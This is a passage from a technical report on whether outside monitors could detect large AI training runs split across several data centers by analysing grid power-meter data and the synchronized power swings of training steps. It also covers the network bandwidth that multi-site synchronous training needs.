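However, anyone can look up the temperature, so a monitor who knows how a site's load responds to heat can subtract the expected response and study what remains. With a correlation of 0.90 between load and temperature, temperature accounts for 81 percent of the variance, and the standard deviation of the remainder is 0.44 times the original. In the example, σ would fall from 10 MW to 4.4 MW, and the ratio at one of twelve sites would rise from 2.5 to 5.7. If the remainders were independent, the pooled ratio would rise to about 20.

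That calculation is probably too optimistic. Ghosh and colleagues based their summer correlation on only two days, and over so short a period almost anything that peaks in the afternoon will appear to follow the temperature. Da Silva and colleagues' model used measured temperatures and still missed the actual load of the six Brazilian sites by 9 percent on average. It was a general model for any shared data center, so one fitted to a single site's history should do better. Even so, an error of a few percent at a 500 MW campus would be as large as the assumed σ of 10 MW.

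Providers also move work between their own sites, to follow cheap electricity or to empty a building for repairs. When inference moves from Ohio to Iowa, Ohio's load falls and Iowa's rises. This makes each meter harder to interpret but leaves the total load almost unchanged, so it lowers ρ and can make it negative. When ρ is negative, pooling works better than it would with independent sites.

### Growth that resembles a run

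A load that lasts 100 days is easier to detect by averaging many readings than from a single one. In the thirty-site split, each site's share is 10 MW and the ratio is 1. If daily average loads had a standard deviation of 10 MW and each day were independent of the last, a 100-day average would have a standard deviation of only 1 MW. A monitor could compare the average for the 100 days of the run with the average for the 100 days before it. The difference would have a standard deviation of 1.4 MW, so the 10 MW rise at a single meter would have a ratio of 7.1.

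In practice, consecutive days resemble each other. If a warm spell or a busy period typically lasted ten days, the 100 days would contain only about ten independent observations, and the ratio would fall to 2.2.

Slow growth is a greater problem, because averaging does not remove it. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, analyzed one to nearly six years of meter data from 54 data centers in Texas for the state's grid operator, ERCOT. On average, the sites used 20 percent of their approved grid capacity in the first 1,000 days, rising to 30 percent by day 2,000. A site with a 1,000 MW connection would therefore grow from 200 to 300 MW over roughly 1,000 days, or 0.1 MW a day. Its average load over one 100-day period would be 10 MW higher than over the period before, the same rise that the thirty-site run would cause.

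Large sites tend to grow in jumps, so a monitor can't rely on subtracting a smooth trend line. Meier and colleagues explain that companies build these sites in modular blocks and add more as they need computing power, and Ghosh and colleagues describe abrupt steps in load when a facility opens or expands. According to Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale*, the Stargate campus in Abilene will have eight buildings and a capacity of 1.2 GW, or 150 MW per building. At least two buildings were running by February 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate of 824 MW of IT power for November implies that most of the campus was running by then. Its meters may have recorded several jumps of around 150 MW in those nine months, each three times one site's share in the six-way split.

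Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the average time from the start of electric service to the start of computing ranged from 19 to 281 days, depending on the type of data center. A rise in load months after a building opened could therefore be a training run or the owner starting to use the building. The size of the grid connection doesn't help much either, because individual sites seldom reach their approved maximum. A site approved for 1,000 MW that draws 300 MW has room for the entire example run.

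The end of a training run may be more useful to a monitor than its beginning. New buildings normally stay in use, so the load they add lasts, while the load from a training run ends after weeks or months. A load that rises by 50 MW and falls by the same amount a hundred days later is hard to explain as new construction. However, the load falls only if the chips are left idle or switched off after the run, and a provider has little reason to leave them unused.

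### Chips that were already busy

So far we have assumed that the training run uses chips that drew no power before it started, which is realistic for a new building. At an existing site, the provider will often take the chips from other work, so the metered load changes only by the difference between the power the old work drew and the power the new work draws.

Let f be the power that the chips and their cooling drew before the run, as a fraction of what they draw during it. The rise at each site is then:

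rise at one site = (1 − f) × P/N

If the earlier work drew 80 percent of the power of training, a 50 MW share raises the meter by only 10 MW. The same reduction applies to a run that the provider does not split. On a single site, the 300 MW run would raise the load by 60 MW, and the detection ratio would be 6 instead of 30. For six sites, with σ at 10 MW and independent variation:

| What the chips did before the run | f | Rise at each site | Ratio at one site | Pooled ratio |
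| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (new or switched off) | 0 | 50 MW | 5 | 12.2 |
| Nothing (switched on but idle) | 0.6 | 20 MW | 2 | 4.9 |
| Other work | 0.8 | 10 MW | 1 | 2.4 |
| An earlier run of the same power | 1 | 0 MW | 0 | 0 |

The value for idle chips comes from da Silva and colleagues, who assumed that an idle server draws about 60 percent of the power it draws at full use. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (2025) also gives 60 percent, but as the share of commercial clouds' energy consumption that comes from idle power. Both figures describe ordinary servers. AI chips may save more power when idle, which would make the start of a run easier to see. The 80 percent for other work is an assumption.

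The chips are likely to be busy before a large training run starts. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* points out that the big cloud companies try to keep their data centers as fully used as possible because the equipment is expensive. If training, experiments and inference each take about a third of AI power, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, a company also has plenty of its own work that a large run could displace. It may even have just finished training another model on the same chips, in which case the meter might record only a pause between the two runs.

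Meier and colleagues note that AI training facilities can start and stop training "at a moment's notice", so such a pause could be short. A billing meter would record the pause if it lasted for much of a 15-minute interval. The reading would show that something had changed at the site, but not that the new work was a different model.

In the example, the work displaced by the run had been drawing 240 MW. If the provider moves that work to newly powered chips at its other sites and those chips use as much power, the load there rises by 240 MW, which, with the 60 MW increase at the training sites, brings the total increase to 300 MW. A monitor with meter data from all the provider's sites would see the full increase, while one that added up only the training sites would see 60 MW. If the company instead postpones or cancels the work, as it might with experiments, the total rises by only 60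 MW, however many meters the monitor has.

### How many sites it takes

A fixed σ of 10 MW overstates the load variation of small sites and understates that of large ones. Setting σ as a percentage of each site's average load is more realistic. The synthetic profile suggested 1.5 to 3.9 percent, so the next table uses 2 percent. It shows roughly how many sites the 300 MW run must be split across for its detection ratio to fall to 3, if all the chips are newly powered.

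| Average load of each site | σ | Watching one meter | Adding all meters, independent variation | Adding all meters, ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MW | 2 MW | 50 sites | 2,500 sites | 90 sites |
| 500 MW | 10 MW | 10 sites | 100 sites | 17 sites |
| 1,250 MW | 25 MW | 4 sites | 16 sites | 6 sites |

Part of a training run is hard to hide at a small site. At a 100 MW site, even a 10 MW share is five times the ordinary load variation, and a provider would need fifty such sites, with 6 MW at each, to bring that ratio down to 3. With sites the size of New Carlisle, four sites with 75 MW each are enough to evade a monitor who checks individual readings from a single meter. Pooling readings from all four sites makes the run detectable again, with a ratio of 6 if their loads vary independently and 4.4 if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.3.

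As far as outsiders know, each reported case of multi-site training involves few sites. Four campuses with an average load of 500 MW, roughly what analysts describe for Google in Iowa and Nebraska, would each have a ratio of 7.5. Two sites of 1,250 MW, comparable to a pair of Microsoft's Fairwater campuses, would each have a ratio of 6. If the chips were new and the sites had stopped growing, a utility could notice the rise at any one of these sites, but it would still have to find out whether a training run caused it.

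Whether the chips were already busy affects this result more than splitting the run does. If their earlier work drew 80 percent of training power, the ratio of load increase to ordinary variation falls to 1.5 at each of the four campuses and 1.2 at each of the two larger sites. Adding the meter readings together raises it to 3 for the four campuses but only 1.7 for the pair. Even if the provider kept the whole run on one 1,250 MW site, the load would rise by only 60 MW and the ratio would be 2.4.

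## Power patterns that the sites of one run have in common

If a run replaces other work on the same chips, the average load at each site may hardly change. The run can still change the load's second-to-second pattern, because synchronous training makes power use rise and fall with every step. Sites that train one model this way wait for each other, so their loads should rise and fall together. There is no reason to expect this of unrelated sites. A monitor could therefore look for sites whose loads rise and fall together, even if neither load looks unusual on its own.

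### Why power rises and falls with each step

In each step of synchronous training, the chips first compute, each on its own part of the work, and then exchange results and wait until all of them have finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, uses data from real training jobs to show that a GPU can draw close to its rated maximum while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. Software can overlap computation and communication to shorten the wait, but most jobs that use data parallelism still have a distinct pause at the end of each step.

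Thousands of GPUs pause at the same moment, so their power swings add up. Choukse and colleagues put the combined swing at tens of megawatts within one data center and up to hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs. In power readings from a large job on H100 servers, they found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or cycles of five seconds down to a third of a second. The example run, with its 5-second steps, is at the slow end of that range.

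The depth of the swing is less certain. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled training power from published measurements. They assumed that power falls by 30 percent on average during synchronization and that computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. The computing equipment in the example draws about 220 MW, so a 30 percent fall would be about 66 MW. If every GPU dropped almost to idle, the fall could approach 120 MW, the GPUs' share of the 300 MW load. Cooling equipment reacts too slowly to add much. Each of six equal sites would therefore see a swing of 11 to 20 MW.

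Some pauses last longer than the exchange at each step, though they happen less often. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that the run can resume after a failure, and the GPUs have little to do while it writes the copy to storage. After a serious failure, the GPUs may also have to wait for the software to replace the broken part and reload the last checkpoint. These pauses can keep a site's load low for long enough to show on a slower meter.

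### What the sites would share

Under strictly synchronous training, no site can begin the next step until every site has finished the current one, so all sites have the same cycle length. With data parallelism, they also pause at almost the same moment, since a signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel the 1,000 km between Microsoft's two Fairwater sites. With pipeline parallelism, the sites hold different layers and wait for each other at different points in the step, so one site's power pattern would follow the other's with a steady delay.

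A shared cycle length is weak evidence by itself that two sites belong to one run, because two companies could easily train models with steps of similar length. Changes in that length are more informative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites reports of overheated GPUs and congested links that slowed training by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes throughput by another 1 to 2 percent over a day. One slow component holds up every chip in a synchronous run, so an overheated server in Georgia would lengthen the steps in Wisconsin too. Two separate runs would speed up and slow down together only by chance.

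A failure should leave a similar trace. If the software stops the whole run while it recovers, the load falls at every site within seconds. In the six-way split, the drop would be up to 20 MW per site. But developers try to avoid such stops. If a run continues at nearly full speed without the failed part, as Gemini 2.5's did, the load at the other sites might hardly change.

The grid can also make power use drop at many sites together. *Large Load Risk* (Henry) describes a transmission line fault on July 22, 2026, after which numerous data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power and about 3,000 MW of load left the grid. A monitor who looked only for simultaneous drops that day would have found many sites that appeared to share a training run. The monitor could identify such an event from records of line faults or from similar drops at neighboring sites that belong to other companies.

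### Comparing the records of two meters

Cross-correlation is the standard way to check whether two records move together. The monitor subtracts each record's average, lines the records up by time and calculates their correlation. The monitor then shifts one record by a second, calculates again, and repeats this for a range of delays. For sites A and B, with loads a and b, the result at a delay of d is:

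correlation at delay d = average of [(a(t) − average a) × (b(t + d) − average b)] / (σ of a × σ of b)

A value near 1 means that B repeats A's rises and falls d seconds later. The monitor should first remove slow changes, such as those that take longer than a minute. Otherwise the result would mostly reflect daily patterns that both sites share, such as warm afternoons and busy evenings.

In the six-way split, suppose each site's power falls by 11 MW for a third of every step. That pattern has a standard deviation of 5.2 MW. If everything else at the site adds independent second-to-second variation of 10 MW, which is an invented figure, the expected correlation between two sites is:

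5.2² / (5.2² + 10²) = 0.21

A correlation of 0.21 is low, but a meter that records every second takes 3,600 readings an hour. If those readings were independent, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.017, less than a twelfth of that. If the other variation persisted for about ten seconds at a time, an hour would contain only about 360 independent readings, and 0.21 would be four times the typical chance value. With 30 MW of other variation, the expected correlation would be only 0.03, and the monitor might need several days of records to distinguish it from chance.

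Long records also help to separate different runs. Suppose one company's steps take 5.00 seconds and another's take 5.05. Their power swings go out of sync and back about every eight minutes. Over two minutes they could look like one run, but over several hours the correlation would mostly average out. The meters need steady clocks for this comparison. A constant error only moves the correlation peak to a different delay, but a drift of a few seconds would blur or erase it.

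### How often a meter has to take a reading

A meter can record a cycle only if it takes more than two readings during it, so a 5-second step requires readings less than 2.5 seconds apart. Billing meters are far too slow because they record only 15-minute or hourly averages.

The readings that grid control rooms already receive may be too infrequent to show the example's cycle. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Department of Energy, gives the usual interval as 1 to 5 seconds. One-second readings would record the cycle. Five-second readings would fall at the same point in every step and show a steady load. If the steps took 5.05 seconds, each five-second reading would fall slightly earlier in the cycle than the one before, and the record would show a slow wave that doesn't exist.

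This error occurred in Texas in October 2024, when a crypto-mining site caused power swings on the state's grid. A device that reported 30 times a second showed a swing of 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz. A faster recorder at the same place showed that the swing was really 50 MW at about 23 Hz.

That slower device was a phasor measurement unit (PMU), which reports the state of the grid 30 to 120 times a second. PMUs misread fast swings but are well proven for swings between 0.1 and 2 Hz, and Chatterjee and colleagues expect training steps to cause swings mostly between 0.1 and 1 Hz. PMUs also timestamp their readings from a shared satellite clock, which solves the clock problem. Many transmission companies already have PMUs, though not necessarily where each data center connects to the grid.

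Companies have reasons unrelated to AI treaties to install more of these instruments. Power swings at the wrong frequency can damage generators, and EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* reports that NERC, North America's grid-reliability body, has directed grid companies to improve how they model and monitor large computing loads. The data a monitor needs may therefore exist before any agreement requires it, but grid companies would still have to share it.

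### What researchers have tested

Most experiments on recognizing training from power use were done on single chips. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, used telemetry (readings from a GPU's own sensors) in a controlled setup with one GPU. The researchers recorded training and inference for two families of language models, Llama and Qwen. They also recorded the training of BERT, an older language model, and ResNet-50, an image model. They gave a detection program examples of Llama training only and measured how much other recordings differed from those examples.

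*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* found that Qwen training, which the program had never been given, was close to the Llama examples. Inference and ResNet-50 training were further away, and BERT was near the boundary. So a program can recognize the training of one family of language models from examples of another, at least on one chip.

The result doesn't establish that a substation meter could do the same. The recordings came from single GPUs, which have no other GPUs to wait for, so they lack the pause that causes the largest power swings in a big run. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single busy A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and found that the training cycle changed its draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. A substation meter would record the shared pause, but it measures the combined draw of tens of thousands of chips, cooling and other work, so much of the fine detail from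 each chip would be lost. A monitor can own such a meter, whereas the operator controls the telemetry.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) avoided that last problem by using an external probe to measure the power of one H200 GPU ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, it distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. But the probe had to be right next to the chip, and no grid meter records nearly as much detail.

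The closest work to detection at a site's grid connection is a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues. They used Ko and Zhu's model to generate the load of a data center in which one large job, either training or inference, took 90 percent of the computing power and small training jobs took the rest. The detection method divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping pieces, finds the strongest frequencies in each and looks for one that persists while drifting slowly. Engineers developed this approach for sonar, to follow the sound of a moving ship.

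The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute periods. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98 percent when the steps were regular but only 23 percent when their frequency drifted moderately. The method needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, because the simulated steps lasted about one second. Several attempts to hide the cycle failed in the simulation, and the most effective attempt required much more computing.

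These results depend on how realistic the simulated loads are. Measurements from whole sites are proprietary, so Ko and Zhu could compare their model only with public recordings and the experience of engineers at Amazon and Meta. Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the inference part and did not check it against measured data. They also searched only for frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The example run, at 0.2 Hz, would fall below that range, although a monitor could extend the range by analyzing longer stretches of the record.

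Even a correct detection shows only that something at the site repeats regularly. Large batches of inference can cause such a pattern, and so can the circuits that control a GPU's power. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, each site would also produce about three false alarms a day, so a monitor would have to combine many periods before drawing a conclusion.

No published study appears to have detected one training run across two sites, either in measurements or in simulation. Kimpson and colleagues simulated only one meter. Ko and Zhu simulated seven data centers on one grid but gave each its own independent jobs. Choukse and colleagues mention that a synchronous job can occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid" and cause visible swings on that grid, but do not compare the loads of two data centers. The shared pattern follows from how synchronous training works, but no one has tested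 whether real meters could pick it out.

In Ko and Zhu's simulation, the frequency of the whole grid followed the data centers' power swings near 1 Hz fairly closely. Instruments in two distant places could therefore record the same rhythm in the grid's frequency when only one site was causing it, so a test would have to compare the power each site draws.

### What could blur the pattern

Other work at the site is the most obvious difficulty. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the method still detected every run when the run's share of the computing power fell to 20 percent. But 50 MW of a split run would be only 10 percent of a 500 MW campus, and about 4 percent of a site the size of New Carlisle. The simulations therefore do not cover the cases where splitting a run would hide it best. Comparing two sites should help, because unrelated jobs at one would not match those at the other.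 Separate meters for each building would help more, if the operator or utility has them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 GPUs, drawing about 10 MW, has no power signature that would distinguish it from outside, because other facilities draw a similar amount of power. This similarity is a good reason not to identify AI sites by the size of their load, but it doesn't rule out a distinctive pattern in how the load changes over time. The swings of a 10 MW site would be small, though, and a meter shared with other customers could easily miss them.

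Operators also smooth their load to protect the grid. In *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025), Microsoft wrote that it had to stabilize the load on the utility to run its largest supercomputers. Smoothing is therefore not a sign that an operator is hiding something, but it weakens the pattern at the grid connection, so a monitor may need a meter closer to the chips.

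Grid companies are starting to propose limits on these swings. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the American Transmission Company, which operates mainly in Wisconsin, would keep repeated changes that take less than 5 seconds below 25 MW, and ERCOT, in Texas, would limit them to 10 MW within 5 seconds. The example run's 66 MW swing would break both limits at a single site. If the run were split evenly across six sites, the swing at each would be 11 MW, which would meet the Wisconsin limit without any smoothing and slightly exceed the Texas one. A split run could therefore keep more of its natural power pattern at each site than the same run on one campus.

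Software updates can also change the pattern. In an ERCOT presentation, *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, Zhang and Rose (2026) list this among the reasons limits are hard to set. Such changes would also make a stored "fingerprint" of a run unreliable. A comparison between sites is less vulnerable, because in a synchronous run an update that changes the step length changes it at every site at once.

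Low-communication training is a more serious problem for this method because the sites no longer need to synchronize with each other at every step. The chips within each site still do, so each meter could show a regular cycle, but the cycles at different sites would drift out of sync. The only shared events would be the occasional synchronizations between sites, which would occur about every eight minutes if the example run synchronized its sites every 100 steps. A monitor would have far fewer shared events to compare, and if the sites kept computing during the exchange, their power might not fall at all.

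## Bandwidth and speed when sites synchronize at every step

Synchronous training makes the power use of distant sites rise and fall together, but it requires a fast link between them. At every step, each site sends an update as large as the model and waits for the others' updates. The example run has 1.7 million steps, so waiting a quarter of a second at each one adds five days. With far too little bandwidth, the same run would take years.

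### One step across several sites

In each step of a data-parallel run, every site calculates a gradient from its own part of the batch. The sites exchange these gradients until each has the same sum, use that sum to update their copies of the model, and start the next step.

The usual method for this exchange is a ring all-reduce, in which each site sends data only to its neighbors in a ring. With six sites, each site divides its gradient into six pieces. A piece starts at one site and moves around the ring, and each site adds its own values before passing it on. Once the piece includes the values from all six sites, it continues around the ring until every site has the finished sum. All the pieces travel at once, so no link is idle.

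With N sites, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient. Epoch AI assumes that data travels around the ring in both directions at once, which halves the load on each direction of a link. Two sites with a single link between them each send the equivalent of one full gradient to the other. Larger two-way rings need slightly less per link, so one gradient per step in each direction is a reasonable estimate for any number of sites. The exchange then takes:

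time per exchange = 5 microseconds × length of the ring in km + data per link ÷ bandwidth

The first term is the propagation delay, the time light needs to travel through the fiber. More bandwidth shortens only the second term.

### The link that the example run needs

One trillion parameters at 16 bits each make a gradient of 16 terabits. If the sites could spread the exchange evenly over the whole 5-second step, they would need 3.2 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction. If they started only after computing and had to finish within 0.25 seconds, so that training took at most 5 percent longer, they would need 64 Tbps. For two sites 1,000 km apart, the signal's round trip takes 10 of those 250 milliseconds, which raises the requirement to 67 Tbps.

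A real run would probably need something in between, depending on when the gradient becomes available. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. The backward pass then calculates the gradient starting with the last layer, so the software can send that layer's values while the GPUs work on earlier layers. The backward pass typically takes about two-thirds of the computing time, or 3.3 seconds here. Spreading the exchange over that period would require 4.8 Tbps.

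However, GPUs usually process a batch in smaller portions called microbatches and add up the gradients as they go, so the total for a layer is complete only during the last microbatch. With eight equal microbatches, the last backward pass takes 0.42 seconds, and the sites would need 38 Tbps to finish the exchange in that time.

These bandwidths are large for an existing network but not for a new cable. A typical long-distance link between two routers has a capacity of a few hundred gigabits to a few terabits per second, according to *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Reddy and colleagues, 2024). Epoch AI assumes that each pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second (Gbps), or 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps) in total. With that equipment, the example run would need four channels in the best case and two fiber pairs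 in the worst.

### Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run

Epoch AI worked through a much larger case to test whether distance rules out synchronous training. It looked for gas power plants in the eastern United States that stand idle for much of the year and found 23 with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, about 10 GW in total. Its design places a data center near each plant and connects them in a 4,800 km ring of fiber. The sites average about 435 MW each, although Epoch AI's introduction mentions a dozen sites, which would have to average about 830 MW to reach the same total.

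The 3.7 million GPUs would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each step would cover 1.1 billion tokens and take just under 5 seconds. The gradient would be 1.15 petabits, and a link of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) would carry it in about 190 milliseconds. Propagation delay would add 24 milliseconds, bringing each exchange to about 220 milliseconds.

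| | Example run on two sites | Epoch AI's design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total power | 300 MW | 10 GW |
| Length of the ring | 2,000 km (there and back) | 4,800 km |
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 72 trillion |
| Gradient | 16 terabits | 1,150 terabits |
| Bandwidth in each direction | 67 Tbps | 6,000 Tbps |
| Time per exchange | 250 ms | About 220 ms |

Even if the GPUs sat idle during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 Tbps. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for burying 4,800 km of cable containing about 120 fiber pairs and $120 million for switches. By comparison, the data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, and the server racks about $150 billion more.

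Most of the cable's cost is for digging. Epoch AI puts installation at about $53,000 per kilometer and each additional fiber pair at $57 per kilometer. A new 1,000 km cable for the example run would cost about $53 million whether it held two fiber pairs or twenty. By comparison, the run's 1,530 racks would cost $4.6 billion at Epoch AI's price of $3 million each. A provider that already owns fiber between its sites, as Microsoft does between its Fairwater data centers, would not need to dig.

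### How far the design depends on its assumptions

The most important assumption is the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps and so fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch further does little to improve the model. Epoch AI estimated this limit at 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from published experiments, which suggest it grows with the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was trained on far less data, in batches of at most 63 million tokens.

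Distance matters much more when steps are short. If the 10 GW run also had to use batches of 63 million tokens, each step would take about 0.28 seconds. A 220-millisecond exchange at each step would lengthen the run from 100 to nearly 180 days, unless the GPUs could keep computing during the exchange. More bandwidth could not bring the delay back down to 5 percent, because the exchange would have to take only 14 milliseconds and light takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.

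Other assumptions are cautious. Epoch AI counts the whole exchange as lost time, although software can overlap part of it with computing. It also treats the entire run as pre-training, but expects much of the computing to go to producing synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, which are easier to divide among sites.

The cost estimate is probably too low because it leaves out amplifiers and transceivers, the devices that convert signals between electricity and light. Epoch AI believes amplifiers would add less than $5 million. At 800 Gbps per channel, the ring would need 7,500 transceivers at each end of each link, or 345,000 in all. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion and make the network about five times as expensive. The network would still cost less than 1 percent as much as the buildings and racks.

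Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, call dedicated high-bandwidth networks between sites impractical because of their high cost and inefficient use of bandwidth. But they seem to mean networks on which every chip can send at full speed to another site. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design would need 44 Pbps for that, more than seven times what the design provides. Construction time may be a greater obstacle than cost. Palak and colleagues point out that laying fiber can take years, and Epoch AI expects permits for cables across state lines to be complicated.

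### Tests over long distances

NVIDIA has reported the most encouraging result from real data centers. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago and then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) fell only from 51 to 49 percent.

The test used a hierarchical all-reduce. The GPUs at each site first combined their gradients, then the two sites exchanged their combined results, and each site distributed the sum to its own GPUs. This keeps most of the traffic within each site. The software also split the exchange between sites into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing.

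A signal's round trip between the two sites took 21 milliseconds. Light in a straight fiber would need about 10, so either the cable route was much longer than 1,000 km or the equipment added delay. A planner who measures distances on a map could underestimate the first term of the formula by half.

NVIDIA, which reported the result, sells the GPUs, the network equipment and support for the software it was promoting. It did not give the link's bandwidth or the length of a step, so outsiders can't calculate how much margin the test had. The test also used 3,072 GPUs, compared with 110,000 in the example. With the same model and batch, a larger cluster finishes each step sooner and has less time to exchange data while it computes, so it may lose more than the 4 percent of efficiency lost in the test.

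In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind spread a model with 12 billion parameters over eight groups of chips in four parts of the United States, without reserving bandwidth. Ordinary synchronous data parallelism was more than 10 to 20 times slower than a run in one data center, which made it unusable, even though the gradient was about 80 times smaller than in the example run. Douillard and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a large project would secure enough bandwidth in advance.

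A simulation from Corning, which manufactures optical fiber, suggests that distance can be a problem even with ample bandwidth. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated two clusters training a GPT-3-sized model (175 billion parameters) on 8,192 GPUs. With H100 GPUs, training took about 26 times as long when the clusters were 1,000 km apart as when they were 0.3 km apart, compared with about 4 times as long with the older, slower A100s. In a smaller configuration, doubling the bandwidth improved the overlap between computing and communication by less than one percentage point.

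The simulated sites exchanged the gradient of each layer separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and if each exchange had to wait for the one before, 96 round trips of 10 milliseconds would take almost a second. In the example run, that would add about a fifth to a 5-second step, unless the GPUs kept computing meanwhile. Such a delay can multiply the training time only if the steps are otherwise very short. The simulation also assumed that GPUs compute at their theoretical maximum speed, which made its steps shorter than real ones. The result is therefore a reason to avoid exchanging data in many small pieces one after another, and it doesn't contradict NVIDIA's test.

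The simulation shows an advantage for hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air and arrives about a third sooner. Corning also has a commercial interest in this result. At 1,000 km, hollow-core fiber reduced the slowdown for H100s from about 26 times to 17, which is still far too slow for a real run. Papavasileiou and colleagues conclude that the best distance between two clusters is 10 to 100 km.

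### What Meta measured

Li and colleagues at Meta draw on production experience and controlled tests. For its multi-building training runs, which began with Llama 4, Meta used data parallelism between buildings and pipeline parallelism between sections of a building. It kept the methods that exchange data more often within a single section. As a result, only 11.3 percent of the traffic crossed between buildings, and almost none of it ran into congestion.

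The links between Meta's buildings have an oversubscription of 1:3 or more, meaning the chips could send at least three times as much data as the links can carry. To test links with less capacity, Li and colleagues switched off some of the 48 connections between two test clusters. With 16 connections left, the oversubscription was 1:4, and with four left it was 1:16.

They also tested a model with 17 billion parameters on a separate cluster of 64 GPUs, where they emulated the slower links. Up to 1:4, it made little difference whether they used data or pipeline parallelism between buildings. At 1:16, data parallelism was 28 percent faster. In a simulation of Meta's production job with 100,000 GPUs, pipeline parallelism was at most 6.6 percent slower, even with four times the usual oversubscription.

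These ratios don't apply directly to long-distance links. In Epoch AI's design, each GPU can send 400 Gbps, so the 55,000 GPUs at one of the example's two sites could together send 22 Pbps. A 64 Tbps link between the sites would have an oversubscription of about 1:340. The link could still be fast enough, because each site combines its gradients before sending them, and the combined gradient is the same size however many GPUs contribute.

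Distance had a small effect in the simulations as long as no data was lost. Increasing the delay on the links from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, roughly the delay over 200 km of fiber, made steps 7 percent longer with data parallelism and 10 percent longer with pipeline parallelism. When two in every 10,000 packets were lost, the same increase in delay made steps 30 percent longer with data parallelism and 93 percent longer with pipeline parallelism.

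A lost packet delays the transfer because the receiver has to request it again, which takes at least one round trip. The method that Li and colleagues simulated also resends everything sent after the missing packet. Meta loses more than 20 times as many packets between regions as within a building. Epoch AI's design accounts for errors in the fiber but not for packets lost to congestion, so it would need a very well-managed network to reach its predicted speed.

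How GPUs exchange data can affect training speed more than the cable between sites does. One of Meta's simulations used rings of 1,024 GPUs and 62 exchanges per step. Data parallelism slowed sharply at a latency of 1,000 microseconds, because each GPU passed on only a small piece of data and spent most of the time waiting for the next one. A hierarchical exchange like NVIDIA's avoids many of these waits. In a test on real hardware, it made steps 7 percent faster at an oversubscription of 1:16 but slightly slower on better links.

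### Whether to send gradients or layer outputs

With pipeline parallelism, the first site sends its layers' outputs to the second, and during the backward pass the second sends back the corresponding gradients, so the sites never need to exchange the full gradient. Palak and colleagues at Microsoft Research recommend this for long distances. They argue that widening the layers increases the amount of computation faster than the amount of data sent between them, so it should be easiest to keep computing during transfers when training the largest models.

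The Atlas system coordinates several such pipelines so that they take turns using the long-distance link at full speed. The slowdown that prompted the work came from an ordinary software setting. On six A100 GPUs, with the delays between sites imitated in software, data parallelism became more than 15 times slower at a delay of 40 milliseconds. The training software used a single internet connection between each pair of machines, and such a connection sends only a limited amount of data before it waits for confirmation. Bandwidth therefore fell from 1,220 megabits per second at a delay of 10 milliseconds to 293 at 40. With many connections in parallel, bandwidth was 5,000 megabits per second at every distance tested.

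On 12 GPUs, Atlas made training up to 17 times faster than older pipeline software that used one connection. When the older software could also use several connections, Atlas was at most 1.8 times faster. Even with Atlas, the GPUs were busy only about 45 percent of the time. A companion system called BubbleTea raised that to 94 percent by filling most of the gaps with inference for other users. A provider could do this simply to avoid wasting expensive chips, but it would also fill in some of the dips in the site's power use that a monitor might look for.

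Researchers disagree on whether to use data or pipeline parallelism between sites. *PowerScale* (2026) calls pipeline parallelism "highly inefficient and brittle" over an ordinary wide-area network and favors data parallelism for sites with limited power. Li and colleagues' results explain much of the disagreement. Data parallelism sends the same amount of data per step regardless of batch size, while pipeline parallelism sends more with every microbatch. In their tests, pipeline parallelism was slower than data parallelism with 44 microbatches, about equal with 22 and faster with fewer. Palak and colleagues used 4 or 16 microbatches, which is in the range where Li and colleagues' results favor pipeline parallelism.

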